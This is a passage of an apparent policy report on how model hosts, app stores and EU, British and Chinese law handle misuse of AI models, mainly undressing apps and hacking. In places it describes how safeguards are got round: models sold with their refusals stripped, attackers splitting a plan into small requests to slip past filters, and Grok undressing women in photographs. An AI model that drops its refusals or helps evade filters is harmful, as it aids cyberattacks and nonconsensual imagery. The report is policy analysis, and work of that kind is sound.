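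Copies are also less of a problem. Anyone can duplicate a public Space, and the duplicate is private by default. But it still runs on Hugging Face's machines, so the company could find and disable it, which it can't do with downloaded weights. Someone who copied the code could run it elsewhere, but they would have to supply the hardware.

Spaces matter much less for hacking. A few free minutes a day are enough to edit photographs but not to run an agent that spends hours probing a network. Hacking requests would also be harder for a host to filter, because a request to find the flaw in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief, whereas a request to undress the woman in a photograph has an obvious purpose. A capable attacker can also split a plan into smaller requests, as the group using Claude Code did. Hosts of strong language models therefore gain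 more from knowing who their customers are and how they behave over time than from judging single requests. The same is probably true of biology, where a legitimate scientist can usually name an employer.

### Hosts that sell models without refusals

All this assumes that the host wants to monitor how customers use its models. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, sells access to open-weight models with their refusals removed. Its latest model in autumn 2026 was a version of GLM-5.3, according to Gizmodo. Customers can use it in a browser or connect their own software to it.

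Abliteration.ai advertises its models for offensive cyber operations, testing other systems' defenses and testing AI agents. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a co-founder says defenders have to be able to imitate attackers. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares such models to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them to do harm. The article also reports that some security companies find the service useful, while others prefer to tune existing models themselves.

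Abliteration.ai could use all the controls a host has, but it makes most of them optional. It advertises access "without content restrictions" on its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*. Customers can add a moderation layer and set their own rules. This helps a business limit how its staff use the model, but it does not stop a customer who means harm. SC Media reports that the company is working on ways to prevent violence but has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

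By default it also keeps no prompts or answers. *abliterated-model*, the page describing one of its models, says the company keeps token counts, times and error codes for billing. (Providers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.) After an attack, investigators could learn from these records when a customer had used the service and how heavily, but not what they had asked for.

A host can have legitimate reasons to delete records of its customers' requests. Companies that handle medical or legal documents want their providers to promise this, and a log of everyone's questions is a target for thieves. But a host that deletes everything can't recognize a customer who spreads an attack over a hundred small requests. One compromise is to keep records for a few weeks and let people read them only if an automated system raises an alarm.

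Hugging Face and Abliteration.ai have similar enforcement gaps for different reasons. Hugging Face bans non-consensual sexual content but leaves filtering to each Space's author, while Abliteration.ai leaves it to the customer on principle. Neither knows much about the people sending requests. To host a free ZeroGPU Space on Hugging Face, an author needs a verified email address and an account more than 30 days old, but visitors don't need an account.

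A hosted model stripped of its safeguards reaches people whom a downloadable one does not, because customers don't need their own hardware to run it. But it is also easier to regulate, because a startup in Palo Alto has an address, a bank account and founders who can receive a court order, whereas the thousands of people who upload stripped models are anonymous and scattered around the world.

### Knowing the customer

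Banks must establish who their customers are, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones. These duties go by the name "know your customer". In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed something similar for cloud computing. American companies that rent out computing power, and foreign companies that resell it, would have had to:

- find out whether each customer was foreign
- collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses
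- verify that customer's identity
- tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks

The proposal carried out two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021, out of concern that foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2021 order still allowed the department to require identity checks, but the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

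Even if it had been in force, the rule would have missed much of the misuse at issue here. It covered services that let customers install and run their own software. That includes renting out machines, but probably not selling only answers from a ready-made model, as Abliteration.ai does. The reporting duty applied to training, so it wouldn't have covered someone who rents a machine to run GLM-5.3. Removing a model's refusals takes a few minutes of computing, far too little to count as training a large model.

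A version for inference providers could be based on spending. Epoch AI's researchers paid roughly $1,000 for each working attack they got from GLM-5.3. A host that verified the identity of anyone spending more than $200 a month would therefore check a customer spending at that rate, but not most casual users. A criminal could split the work among five accounts or use someone else's ID, and the threshold would have to fall as models got cheaper. A spending threshold would not help with sexual images, which cost a few cents or nothing to make.

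Routing services would complicate any rule requiring identity checks, because the host that runs the model may never learn who sent the request. The router would have to do the checking or pass on proof that it had done so. Hosts in other countries are a larger gap, since any of them can serve the same open weights. Identity checks therefore work best for closed models, and for open-weight models they work only to the extent that the main hosting countries adopt them together.

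### What people can run themselves

How much use escapes these controls depends mainly on how much memory people's own computers have. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, with about a fifth added for working space, a model needs

memory in gigabytes = 0.6 × billions of parameters

The rental prices below are the hourly rates in Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* for the cheapest suitable graphics hardware with some room to spare.

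| Parameters | Memory needed | Can a consumer machine hold it? | Rental per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 5 GB | Yes, an ordinary recent laptop | $0.40 |
| 32 billion | 19 GB | Yes, a gaming card with 24 GB | $0.80 |
| 70 billion | 42 GB | Only with two cards, or a computer with 64 GB of shared memory | $1.80 |
| 120 billion | 72 GB | Only an expensive desktop or laptop with about 128 GB of shared memory | $2.50 |
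| 700 billion | 420 GB | No | $20 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,680 GB | No | About $60, for three linked machines |

The largest model that fits on a top consumer graphics card with 32 GB has about 53 billion parameters. Users can run larger models by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory, but this makes the model slower. Suitable models have also become easier to find. Hugging Face announced on June 30 that visitors could filter the site's models by what will run on their own hardware, even without signing in (*Changelog*, 2026).

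Image models can run on home computers. Two open-weight image editors that became popular in 2025, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, have about 12 and 20 billion parameters, so compressed versions fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that making an adapter that imitates a person could take as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a card with 24 GB of memory. Anyone with that equipment and a little skill can avoid a host's filters by running the model themselves.

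The people who sent those 655 requests to AI Forensics had nevertheless chosen a free web page. Some may have lacked a suitable computer and others patience, and a filter on the page would have stopped both. They could then try a specialist nudify site, although the EU has banned such services since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Filtering by hosts could therefore prevent a good deal of casual abuse, but it can't stop committed producers.

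The reverse is true for cyberattacks, because the strongest open-weight models need rented hardware. A single user has good reason to pay a host per token instead of renting a machine. At Abliteration.ai's rate of about $5 per million tokens, a machine that costs $20 an hour is cheaper only if it processes more than 4 million tokens an hour, or roughly 1,100 a second. One person typing questions uses far fewer, though a group running many agents at once might use that many.

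A serious criminal group can still afford to rent the machine, since a week of continuous use at $20 an hour costs $3,360. The cloud company normally sees only that a customer is running some program on a graphics card. Identity checks on rentals would at least give investigators a name, though it would sometimes be the wrong one.

Users may not need to rent hardware for long. If Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly small models catch up still holds, a model with the hacking skills that required a $20-an-hour rented machine in late 2026 could run on a gaming graphics card by the end of 2027.

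## What have app stores done about harmful AI apps?

Most people use AI on a website or in a phone app rather than running a model themselves, and outside China nearly every phone app comes from Apple's App Store or Google's Play Store. Google's rules ban apps that undress people in photographs, and Apple's ban sexual material in general. Both stores have still carried dozens of undressing apps, which they removed mostly after outsiders sent them a list.

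### What a store can do that a repository can't

Apple and Google review an app before anyone can download it, and again when its developer submits an update, whereas Hugging Face publishes a model first and deals with complaints later. Apple said that it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected over 1.9 million, about a quarter. It reviewed roughly 21,000 submissions a day, eight times the number of models that people upload to Hugging Face each day, so a large volume does not by itself rule out checking in advance. The checks are quick, though. An Apple executive testified in 2021 that the company had about 500 reviewers. If it still does, each handles about 60 submissions in a working day and can spend about eight minutes on each, with some help from software.

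After approving an app, a store can still drop it from search results, so that casual users don't come across it, or close the developer's account. The store also handles most subscriptions and in-app purchases, so it can cut off the income of an app that breaks its rules. Card companies used a similar power to get Civitai to ban models of real people, which years of press coverage had failed to do. A store's power over payments has weakened in the United States, where an April 2025 court order lets iPhone apps send customers to outside websites to pay.

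A rejected developer also has few other ways to reach users. When Civitai tightened its rules, many of its users moved to a similar site, but in most countries iPhone owners have no other app store. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading). Google announced in 2025 that developers of sideloaded apps would have to verify their identity too, starting with Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026.

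App stores control only apps. Someone who can't find an undressing app in a store can open a website in the phone's browser instead. Undressing services are also easy to find on Telegram and Discord, according to *Sexualized images on X* by Marsh, who heads technology research at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. Marsh also found accounts on X that rank these tools and run competitions for free credits.

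Apps can also change after review. Most AI apps send the user's photograph to a model on a server, and the developer can replace that model or turn off its filter without submitting anything to the store.

### Undressing apps in both stores

*Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, describes how the group tested apps in both stores. Its staff searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to undress the women or, if it was a face-swapping app, to put their faces on nude bodies. They used only free features, and judged apps that had none by the templates on their home screens.

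The Tech Transparency Project found 64 apps that could do this, 47 in Apple's store and 55 in Google's, with 38 in both. In April the group published a second investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, which used a more uniform method. The testers set up new accounts, entered seven search terms and tried the first ten results for each, including advertisements.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
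| Apple apps that could undress women | 47 | 18 of the 46 that came up |
| Google apps that could undress women | 55 | 20 of the 49 that came up |
| Lifetime downloads of these apps | More than 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | More than $122 million |
| Apps Apple removed afterwards | 28 by its own count, 27 by the group's | 15 |
| Apps Google removed afterwards | 31 | 7 |

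The smaller numbers in April don't mean that the stores had improved, because the testers stopped at ten results per search. The download figures also greatly exaggerate how many people made nude images, because they include everyone who ever installed one of these apps for any purpose. DreamFace, with more than 10 million downloads, also makes talking avatars and lip-sync videos. Bodiva, which offered templates for turning photographs into pornographic videos, had a little over 10,000. The group also counted apps that went no further than bikinis or lingerie. It argues that these break Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people, but the maker of the chatbot app Kindroid replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition".

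After the January removals, about 20 of the apps on the group's list were still in Apple's store and 24 in Google's. Bonifield, a reporter for The Verge, wrote that Apple had later restored two of the apps it removed. Other developers kept their apps in the store by changing them. When the group retested DreamFace and RemakeFace for the April report, neither produced nudity, but both could still put a woman in a bikini. Collart, which in January had made a video of a woman taking off her dress, rejected a similar request. Apple had warned developers that it would remove apps that did not fix violations, which is a serious threat to a company with paying subscribers.

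The stores also helped people find the apps. When a tester typed "AI NS" into Apple's search box, Apple suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and that search brought up several undressing apps. Apple's suggestions led to nine such apps in all, and Google's led to two. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was a paid advertisement for an app that could undress women. The April investigation also found 31 undressing apps rated suitable for minors. Google said that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings in its store. A store could fix its search suggestions and advertising without judging individual apps if it refused to suggest a short list of words or sell ads against them. Apple already made no suggestions for "nudify".

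Testing the apps is not hard either, since it takes only one photograph and a few minutes, unlike a test of hacking skill. Indicator, which covers online deception, reported that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown had tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores by hand. Of these, 109 could make deepfake nudes, 16 refused some attempts, and the remaining 30 presumably refused them all. The researchers tested a whole category of ordinary-looking apps, so their result doesn't depend on anyone searching for "nudify".

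Harmful apps most likely pass review because reviewers compare an app with what its developer says it is for. Google's ban covers apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", and few apps claim that. This would also explain why two investigations seem to conflict. AlgorithmWatch used the stores' data tools for researchers, and Marsh reports that its tests so far suggest that really obvious undressing apps are hard to find there. The Tech Transparency Project found many because it tried apps that advertised something else. Hugging Face seems to have the same weakness when it judges hacking models by their descriptions.

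The Tech Transparency Project suggests that money may be the reason, since the stores earn from the ads and take up to 30% of subscriptions. But 30% of $117 million is about $35 million, spread over several years and two companies, while Apple's services business brings in more than $100 billion a year. Apple and Google have a stronger interest in keeping review fast and cheap for all developers, and a nudity test for every photo app would slow it down a little. A store could run the test automatically, much as Bouchaud and Faddoul did with Hugging Face's Spaces, and repeat it at random to catch apps that change after approval.

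### Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X gave its users a picture-editing feature powered by the chatbot Grok. Users soon used it to undress women and girls in photographs and posted the results publicly. On January 9, 2026, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google, asking them to remove both the X app and the separate Grok app from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem, according to Wyden's office. PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X* quotes the senators as asking for at least a temporary removal during an investigation. A coalition of women's and advocacy groups also asked for both apps to be removed.

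Apple and Google defend their control over phones, in public and in court, by saying that their app stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators wrote in their letter that doing nothing about X would undermine that claim, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple, Google Pressured to Ban Musk’s X, Grok Apps*.

Both apps stayed in both stores. X first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers and then said it would stop the chatbot from putting real people into bikinis and other revealing clothes. Bonifield contrasted the apps' continued availability with Apple's quick removal of ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, in October 2025 at the Justice Department's request.

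ICEBlock was a small, single-purpose app that the federal government wanted removed. X has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom never made such an image, and the request to remove it came from three members of the minority party. Musk's AI company, xAI, was already suing Apple over how the App Store ranks AI apps, so removing Grok could have given it another argument in court. The stores' written rules were the same for everyone, but enforcing them against Musk was much riskier.

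Removing X from the app stores would have been a clumsy remedy, because people could still have used it in a browser and the harm came from one feature that X could restrict for everyone at once. A store's main power over an app this large is the threat of removal, which it can make in private, so the public record can't show how much influence Apple and Google had. Regulators were also pressing X at the time. Indonesia blocked Grok, and on January 26 *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal European Commission investigation into whether X had properly assessed the feature's risks.

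By April, the Grok app was refusing the Tech Transparency Project's requests to undress women. But an iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, which used xAI's model, produced a topless picture when a tester asked for one. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the moderation settings. If Apple had removed Grok in January, this app would still have been in its store. xAI was in a better position than Apple to stop the misuse, because every app that rents its model sends requests to its servers.

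Seck and Maier wrote in March 2026, in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, that the EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, applies to Grok as a feature of X but may not apply to a stand-alone undressing app. For such an app, the app store was then the only company involved that the Act clearly covered. EU lawmakers have since agreed on a ban on undressing services, which applies to the app makers themselves from December 2, 2026.

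### DeepSeek

Governments have also tried to use the stores to restrict AI apps, most often DeepSeek's chatbot, which spread around the world in January 2025. They objected to how the app handles personal data, which it sends to servers in China, and not to what the model could do.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on January 28, 2025. The company answered the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, that European privacy law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), officials confirmed on January 30 that the app was gone from both stores, but found that the website still worked and that registered users could still use the service. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and addressed the order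 to DeepSeek alone.

A year later, DeepSeek was preparing a version of its chatbot for Italy, a country it had said it never entered. Italy's competition authority had opened its own case, and The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reported that the company had promised to report on its changes within 120 days. It faced a fine of up to €10 million if it failed to make them.

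DeepSeek agreed to suspend its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator recommended it (Fortune, *China's DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea's app stores*, 2025). New downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on February 15, 2025, but people who already had the app kept it. The Korea Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek had passed user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and that the regulator called the suspension voluntary. In April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had also sent abroad what people typed into the chatbot. The regulator let the company decide when to return to app stores, The Asia Business Daily reported.

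Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published it in Korean and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The suspension gave the regulator leverage because DeepSeek was losing new users in a market it wanted and had to meet at least some of the regulator's demands to return.

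On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did none of these, so on June 27 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The Act requires stores to assess such a report and decide on it, but doesn't require them to remove the app.

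Both companies refused to block the app. In her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection said she would file a complaint through the stores' internal procedure and might then go to an out-of-court settlement body. She still called the notice a pragmatic way to deal with serious privacy violations.

The law professor Theodore Christakis thinks Kamp chose the wrong legal tool, and the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarizes his two objections. He argues that under the European privacy regulators' own guidelines, an app that collects data directly from its users does not legally "transfer" that data to China, so the violation Kamp named may not exist. He also objects that a non-binding notice makes Apple and Google judge a difficult privacy dispute, and that an app could end up illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.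 When a company has no European office and refuses to cooperate, he would use a formal order, which binds the store and which the parties can challenge in court.

Christakis's second objection is the stronger one for AI apps in general. If specialists can disagree about whether DeepSeek broke the law, a store has little reason to side with one regulator and lose a popular app. If the store received an order, it would only have to remove the app, not judge whether the app was legal. Berlin's notice tested whether the stores would remove an app when its developer refused to withdraw it, and both declined. The Italian and South Korean cases did not test this because DeepSeek withdrew the app itself.

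Even if the app stores had removed DeepSeek's app, people could still have used its models, because the company publishes their weights and other firms run them in their own apps. That hardly matters for a privacy complaint, since a copy on a German server need not send data to China, but it would matter a great deal if the complaint were about a dangerous capability, because the model would have the same capability in any other app.

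### China's filing checks

China has put a duty on the stores themselves. Its rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video, took effect in January 2023. They require app stores to verify that such an app has completed the official security assessment and filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it. Separate rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. Together they work roughly like this:

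1. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or image generator capable of influencing public opinion tests its model against an official standard.
2. It files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which examines the service. The regulator publishes the names of services that pass.
3. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter registration.
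4. The store checks this status when it reviews the app.

The standard published in February 2024 requires testers to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Since September 2025, stores must also ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, check how they label it.

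Under this arrangement, the store doesn't have to work out what a model can do or interpret the law, which Western reviewers fail to do. A regulator has already decided whether to approve the service, and the store only has to look up the result. Checking a list takes little effort and produces few false alarms. The developer and the state do the harder work, and the regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. A similar list for a site like Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models, would take far more work to compile.

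Public information about enforcement is sporadic. At the start of August 2023, two weeks before China's generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. It told at least one developer that its app included content illegal in China and mentioned the need for a license. In April 2025 the regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, whose targets included unfiled services and "one-click undressing" features. In June it announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, AI agents and "mini-programs", which run inside larger apps such as WeChat. It did not say how many of these the app stores had removed, or how many it had acted against because they lacked a filing. There is also no public count of the unfiled apps that got through, so outsiders can't calculate how well the stores keep them out.

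Apple's behavior suggests that a clear duty changes what a store does. In 2023 it removed the apps in China before the deadline, but it kept DeepSeek in Germany, where the notice left the decision to Apple. Fear of the Chinese government probably explains part of the difference. China's check also keeps out foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of the official test concerns political speech, so a democracy that copied the mechanism would need a much narrower test.

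The filing system does little about hacking or biological weapons. The 31 risks in the 2024 standard are mostly about political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, and its question sets do not test whether a model can break into a network or help someone grow a pathogen. The filing requirement covers services for the public, so someone who downloads weights from ModelScope and runs them privately never goes through a store check. A serious attacker would run a model that way or rent one through an API, and would not need a phone app.

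## What does European and British law require of platforms that host models?

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has covered online services of all sizes since February 2024, a company that stores other people's files mostly has to respond when someone reports an illegal one. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. European law has no equivalent of China's list of approved AI services, which a store can check. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to do more in advance. Lawmakers wrote all these rules for posts, pictures and finished apps, which makes the rules hard to apply to a file of model weights.

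### Notices, reasons and appeals

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a host from liability for an illegal file that a user has stored with it, as long as the host doesn't know about the file. Once it knows, it keeps this hosting exemption only if it quickly removes the file or blocks access to it. In a claim for damages, a host can also lose the exemption if it knows facts that make the illegality obvious. A host that loses the exemption is liable only if a prosecutor or victim shows which law it broke.

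Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act stops EU countries from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. Under Article 7, hosts don't lose their exemption from liability just because they search voluntarily. Hugging Face could therefore choose to compare every upload with a list of banned models, but an EU government couldn't order it to inspect all its files for signs of illegality.

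Most of a host's duties begin when somebody sends it a notice. The procedure is called notice and action:

1. The person reporting a file explains why it is illegal and gives its exact address, usually with their own name and email.
2. The host has to decide in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and tell the person what it decided.
3. If the host removes the file, makes it harder to find or suspends the account, it must send the uploader a statement of reasons. This covers the facts it relied on, the law or house rule it applied, and how to appeal.
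4. Either side can complain to the platform about the decision for at least six months.
5. Either side can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform, or to a court.

Under Article 16, a notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Most people can recognize a photograph of child abuse as illegal, but few could decide whether a language model that answers questions about network attacks breaks any law. A host that does nothing after a notice about such a model may therefore keep its exemption.

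The DSA sets no deadline in hours for removing content. In an October 2026 policy brief, *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues point out that no EU law sets a fixed time for removing AI-made intimate images, whereas British and American rules now allow 48 hours. For terrorist content, a separate EU regulation gives hosts one hour after an official removal order.

National regulators can certify expert organizations as trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle first. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge, in *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, mention two that deal with online harassment and intimate images, HateAid and Point de Contact. They also note that platforms don't always cooperate with flaggers or with the out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. A flagger familiar with model repositories could still achieve more than the journalists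 at Transformer, who sent Hugging Face dozens of links but got only some of the models removed, because the company would have to decide on each of the flagger's links and explain its decisions.

Platforms must also warn, and then suspend, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Hugging Face left up the few accounts behind most of the celebrity models that Transformer reported. That broke the rule only if the models were manifestly illegal, which is far from clear. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from the rules on appeals, flaggers and repeat offenders. Hugging Face is too big to be exempt, but a smaller site such as Civitai may qualify.

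### Is Hugging Face a very large platform?

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess each year how their services contribute to "systemic risks", which include gender-based violence, then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission supervises them directly. This group includes Apple's App Store and Google Play. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) counts app stores as online marketplaces.

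The Commission doesn't appear to have designated Hugging Face, but it has begun to designate AI services. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, alongside the platforms Reddit and Roblox, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The three have four months to comply. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge had described ChatGPT as the kind of service that seemed to escape designation.

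User numbers are a poor measure of a repository's influence. When an app's server runs a model downloaded from Hugging Face, the people who chat with the model never visit the site, so they don't count as its users. A repository could supply half the AI apps in Europe and stay below the user threshold.

Below the threshold, the regulator of the country where a company is established supervises it. Hugging Face's 2024 comments on the DSA's reporting rules carry the letterhead of a company registered in Paris, so its main regulator is probably France's Arcom. This makes Arcom the most important of the three bodies that France's high commissioner for children sent AI Forensics' findings to in July.

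### What the Court of Justice has decided

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has interpreted the hosting exemption several times, though so far in cases about posts, videos and advertisements. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that a platform loses the exemption when it knows about specific illegal material, but not when it knows only in general that some users break the law. On this reading, a report that most of the popular image editors on a site can undress people isn't enough by itself to remove the host's exemption, but a notice with the address of each editor might be.

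In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the Court allowed national judges to order a host to remove copies of a post they had found illegal, along with equivalent posts, if the host doesn't have to assess the equivalent posts itself. A repository could easily obey such an order for exact copies of a model by matching their hashes. Compressed copies do the same thing as the original, which is a good argument for calling them equivalent, but they are harder to find because the repository would need a lineage test, and those tests are sometimes wrong.

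*Russmedia*, decided on December 2, 2025, went much further. An advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site had presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site took it down within an hour of hearing from her, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that the site was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The site should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, checked whether the advertiser had a lawful basis for posting them, and taken steps to prevent copying. It could not rely on the hosting exemption, because that exemption doesn't limit a controller's duties under the GDPR.

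An adapter that imitates a real person may fall under the same reasoning. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model tuned to mimic one person's voice contains that person's data. An adapter tuned to draw one person's face is hard to distinguish from such a model. If the adapter's name or sample pictures are sexual, the data probably also concern the person's sex life and so fall in the GDPR's most protected category. Hugging Face would then have to check such adapters before publication if a court considered it a controller.

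That condition may well not be met. The classifieds site had reserved the right to reuse and modify its advertisements for its own purposes, and the Court gave weight to this. A repository's terms may claim less. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge think the Court had the right instinct but used the wrong law, and they cite Kuczerawy and Stalla-Bourdillon, who argue that the ruling imposes "adjudicative know-your-user obligations" and expands surveillance by platforms. This criticism is stronger for a general website, where almost any post can mention a person, than for a repository, where adapters of real people are a recognizable kind of file and 15 minutes is enough to look at one. *Russmedia* is of little use against hacking models, because their danger doesn't come from anyone's personal data.

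### When is the model itself illegal?

The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, "in itself or in relation to an activity" such as selling a product. Model weights are information, so they can be illegal content, but only if another law makes them illegal. An illegal picture doesn't make the model that generated it illegal, and a report of a fake nude gives the host knowledge only of the picture.

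Courts disagree about whether a model can be illegal because of what it has memorized. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they could reproduce, and that this counted as copying. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it didn't store them. Both were first-instance rulings about copyright. If courts extended the Munich approach to images of child abuse, a repository might be hosting illegal material in files that look like any others, and it would rarely have the kind of knowledge that ends its exemption from liability.

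A law can also ban supplying a tool regardless of what the file contains, as laws against hacking tools do. The AI Act's new ban does the same, but it covers only AI systems, which do not include models.

### Provider, distributor or neither

The AI Act regulates AI systems and "general-purpose" AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A model becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as an interface. A repository page with a download button therefore offers a model, while a Space, where visitors type a request and get a picture, is a system.

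The AI Act's duties depend on a company's role. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording of the definitions. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A distributor is someone else in the supply chain who makes an AI system available in the EU, and this definition doesn't mention models.

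| What is on the site | What it is under the AI Act | Hugging Face's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model that Hugging Face trained and published | A model, often a general-purpose one | Provider |
| Someone else's weights | A model, often a general-purpose one | Neither provider nor distributor |
| Someone else's adapter | An add-on to a model, which the Act doesn't define | Neither provider nor distributor |
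| Someone else's Space | A system | Possibly distributor |

So the largest distributor of AI models is mostly not a "distributor" as the AI Act defines the term. Even for Spaces, being classed as one would change little, because the Act's duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 2(5) also leaves the DSA's liability rules unchanged, so a host that qualifies for the liability exemption keeps it when what it hosts is illegal under the AI Act.

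The Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source license, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have to meet its transparency rules. Developers of open general-purpose models are exempt from some duties if they make no money from the model and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. This second exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which summarizes the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

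Under the same guidelines, people who modify a model become its provider if the change is significant, which the Commission judges by whether it took more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Stripping a model's refusals takes far less. Epoch AI put several leading Chinese open-weight models at around 5 × 10^24 operations, a third of which is about 1.7 × 10^24. Ten high-end graphics cards, each doing roughly 10^15 operations per second, do 3 × 10^18 in five minutes, more than 500,000 times too little. The uploader of an abliterated model therefore takes on none of the duties of a general-purpose model's provider, even if the original developer had to assess the model for its hacking risks. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could take a different view.

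### The ban on nudification

The EU added its ban on undressing tools to Article 5 of the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 8, 2026, and companies had until December 2 to comply. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

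Plenty of ordinary image generators could do this if somebody tried hard enough, so paragraph 1a narrows the ban on supplying such systems. It applies in two situations:

- **Purpose.** The system is intended to make the prohibited material.
- **Outcome.** The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system is built or what it offers users. They can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse.

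The purpose test depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Like Hugging Face's policy on hacking tools, it catches people who are open about what they are offering. The outcome test looks at what the system does, so a provider can't escape it by choosing a bland name. A tester can check the outcome by giving the system a photograph and a plain request. If the request works repeatedly, the outcome is reproducible, and after the Grok scandal few providers of image editors could call it unforeseeable.

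Recital 12, reproduced in full in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, and notice and action. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge complain that the amendment gives little guidance on adequacy. The recital sets no specific threshold, but the Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until January 8, 2027, could supply one.

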